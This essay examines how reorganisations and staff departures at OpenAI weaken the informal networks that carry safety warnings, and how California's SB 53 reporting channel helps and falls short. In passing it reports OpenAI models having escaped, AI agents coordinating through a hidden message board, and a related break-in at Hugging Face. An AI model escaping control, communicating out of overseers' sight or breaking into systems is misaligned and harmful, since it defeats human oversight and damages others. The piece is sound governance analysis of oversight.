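The share of serious problems that lead to action is a better measure than the number of delayed launches. A company may delay fewer launches because it finds problems earlier, or because nobody dares to ask for a delay.

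No AI developer has published measurements of how reorganisations or departures affect the informal networks around its safety teams. Developers' message logs and incident records probably contain much of the necessary information. A researcher could learn a good deal from who wrote to whom and when, without reading the messages. Employees might object even to that, and they would have good reason to if managers could see the results.

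The Hugging Face breach is the closest thing to a test, and it supports neither side well. All three early signs came before news of the July merger and before the reported split of Preparedness. A Preparedness team with its own head existed at the time, and the company still failed to connect what different employees had seen, so having a central team was not enough. But nobody has said whether those employees told Preparedness about the signs, so we don't know whether the team had the reports it needed to connect them.

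The reorganisation may also have affected people before it became official. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation just as those models were found to have escaped. Somebody who expects a new manager next month may put off raising a vague concern. There is no evidence that this happened in May or June, but such delays would be a drawback of reorganising even if the new structure were better.

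In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity, and it moved some of the testing into more isolated environments. This counts slightly in favour of the new structure, because whoever now handles such assessments evidently still had enough influence to slow the work. However, OpenAI had defined that level in advance and had just had a very public accident, so the warning was easy to act on. The episode doesn't show how the company would treat an odd result that no threshold covers.

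Staff opinion is divided. According to CTech, one source told the Financial Times of a growing worry that the company was not focused enough. Another told Axios that the summer's departures were a long-overdue clearing out of weak leaders, which may be true of some of those who left. Neither remark is about whether warnings get through.

### What leaves with the people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than staging a coordinated walkout. He had left OpenAI that April, so he made the estimate as an outsider. In its statement to Goldman, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the number.

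If he was right, the group lost a little under half its members but about 72 percent of its possible working relationships, since thirty people can form 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2) and sixteen can form 120. Most of the original pairs probably rarely spoke, so the real loss may have been smaller. It may also have been larger, if the people everyone consulted were among those who left.

Some departures remove a person who connected teams without belonging to any of them. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until she announced her departure in September 2024, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. One source of tension was presumably the launch of GPT-4o, for which staff had nine days of safety testing. Murati was far too senior to count as middle rank, and settling disputes takes authority as well as contacts. Even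 if a company gives her successor the same authority, it can't make both sides trust that person.

Handing work to another team helps only if that team lasts. Brundage passed some of his team's projects to Achiam in October 2024. About 16 months later, OpenAI closed Achiam's team and made him its chief futurist, and by August 2026 he had left too. An employee who wanted to know why a project began or what an earlier test had found might have had to trace the answer through two closed teams whose leaders had both left.

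Closing a team can also persuade others to leave. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left after him and told colleagues on Slack that the company no longer seemed to have a place for that kind of work. The bank tellers in Krackhardt and Hanson's example had similarly left to follow people they trusted. Brundage left voluntarily, so it isn't clear whether his departure or his team's closure influenced the researcher more.

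Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August 2026 after less than a year. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, so her post was a case of key-person dependence. OpenAI had tried to avoid this problem in its Safety Advisory Group, whose chair was supposed to change every year to balance continuity with fresh views. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left the company in July 2026. With a planned rotation, someone else has already learned the job before the previous chair resigns, but the new chair doesn't automatically gain the contacts their predecessor built up in other teams.

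### Contacts between rival companies

People who leave one AI developer often join another and keep some of their old contacts. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Lilian Weng, who led safety systems at OpenAI before Heidecke, joined Thinking Machines. Kokotajlo said he still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI. A departure may therefore create a link between two companies, even though it breaks one inside the company the person left.

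The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, is further but limited evidence that employees of rival firms are in contact. Someone had to write it and get it to people at competing companies, but a few organisers or an outside group could have done most of that. The other signatories only needed to read the text and add their names, so two of them may never have spoken to each other.

The letter is even weaker evidence of how safety information flows day to day. Employees of competing companies can safely discuss supporting a public position, but an unexplained test result is usually confidential. The routine security courtesy that led OpenAI and Hugging Face to connect their investigations is a better guide to daily contact. Alignment researchers at different companies may be friends but have no comparable routine for telling each other that a model did something strange.

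### What California's law requires

A formal channel can survive a reorganisation better than a friendship can. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to provide a formal channel since January 2026. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

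The act opens the channel to *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk means, broadly, that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers particular causes, such as help with making biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

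The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

These rules deal with several weaknesses of relying on personal contacts. A new employee can use the channel without knowing anybody. A manager can't quietly let the matter drop, because the company must answer the employee every month. The report also reaches the board, so directors don't have to rely on what the chief executive mentions at a meeting, the way OpenAI's directors did in 2022.

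However, the legal deadlines are long for a fast-moving test. About 46 days passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board at OpenAI and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. If an employee had reported the board on the first day, the company would have had to update them at least once by the time of the break-in, but it might not yet have had to report to the directors. A sensible company would act much faster, as the law allows, but the law doesn't set a deadline for stopping anything.

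Reorganisations may also affect who can use the channel. The definition depends on a person's responsibilities, so a tester who moves to a product team remains covered if she still assesses these risks. She may lose coverage if her new job doesn't include that work, even though she knows more about the dangers than most of her colleagues. A product engineer who never had such duties but notices a problem may also be excluded. Contractors, who already had few ways to report problems, are generally not employees. A company can open its channel to all of these people, but the law doesn't require it to.

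SB 53 separately forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees for reporting these dangers or violations to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. An informal coordinator often lacks that authority. The provision also doesn't cover reports to outside researchers, so it wouldn't protect the kind of contact that Mikita Balesni says lost him OpenAI's trust. Other laws may protect some of these conversations.

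### Reporting a violation and passing on an odd observation

The OpenAI team that saw an agent using the message board in May would probably not have used a channel like this, because a few notes in a software store are unlikely to look like a danger to 50 lives. An employee might have had better grounds for reporting a violation of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But she would have needed to know the framework well enough to recognise a departure from it. A former OpenAI employee told a journalist in 2025 that it was never really clear what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

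An anonymous form for reporting wrongdoing is badly suited to discussing an odd observation. Someone who reports a violation has already reached at least a tentative conclusion, but someone who has noticed something odd usually has a question, such as whether anyone else has seen an agent do the same thing. The useful answer may come from a colleague who has no authority but saw it last week.

A company could keep a separate log in which anyone, including contractors, can record strange behaviour in a sentence or two without saying whether it is dangerous. People would stop using the log if nobody replied, and somebody would have to sort the entries if there were hundreds a week. That person would need to know enough biology, cybersecurity and alignment research to see when two entries are related, and know whom to call about them. If only one person can do this, the company will need to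 train a second before it next reorganises.
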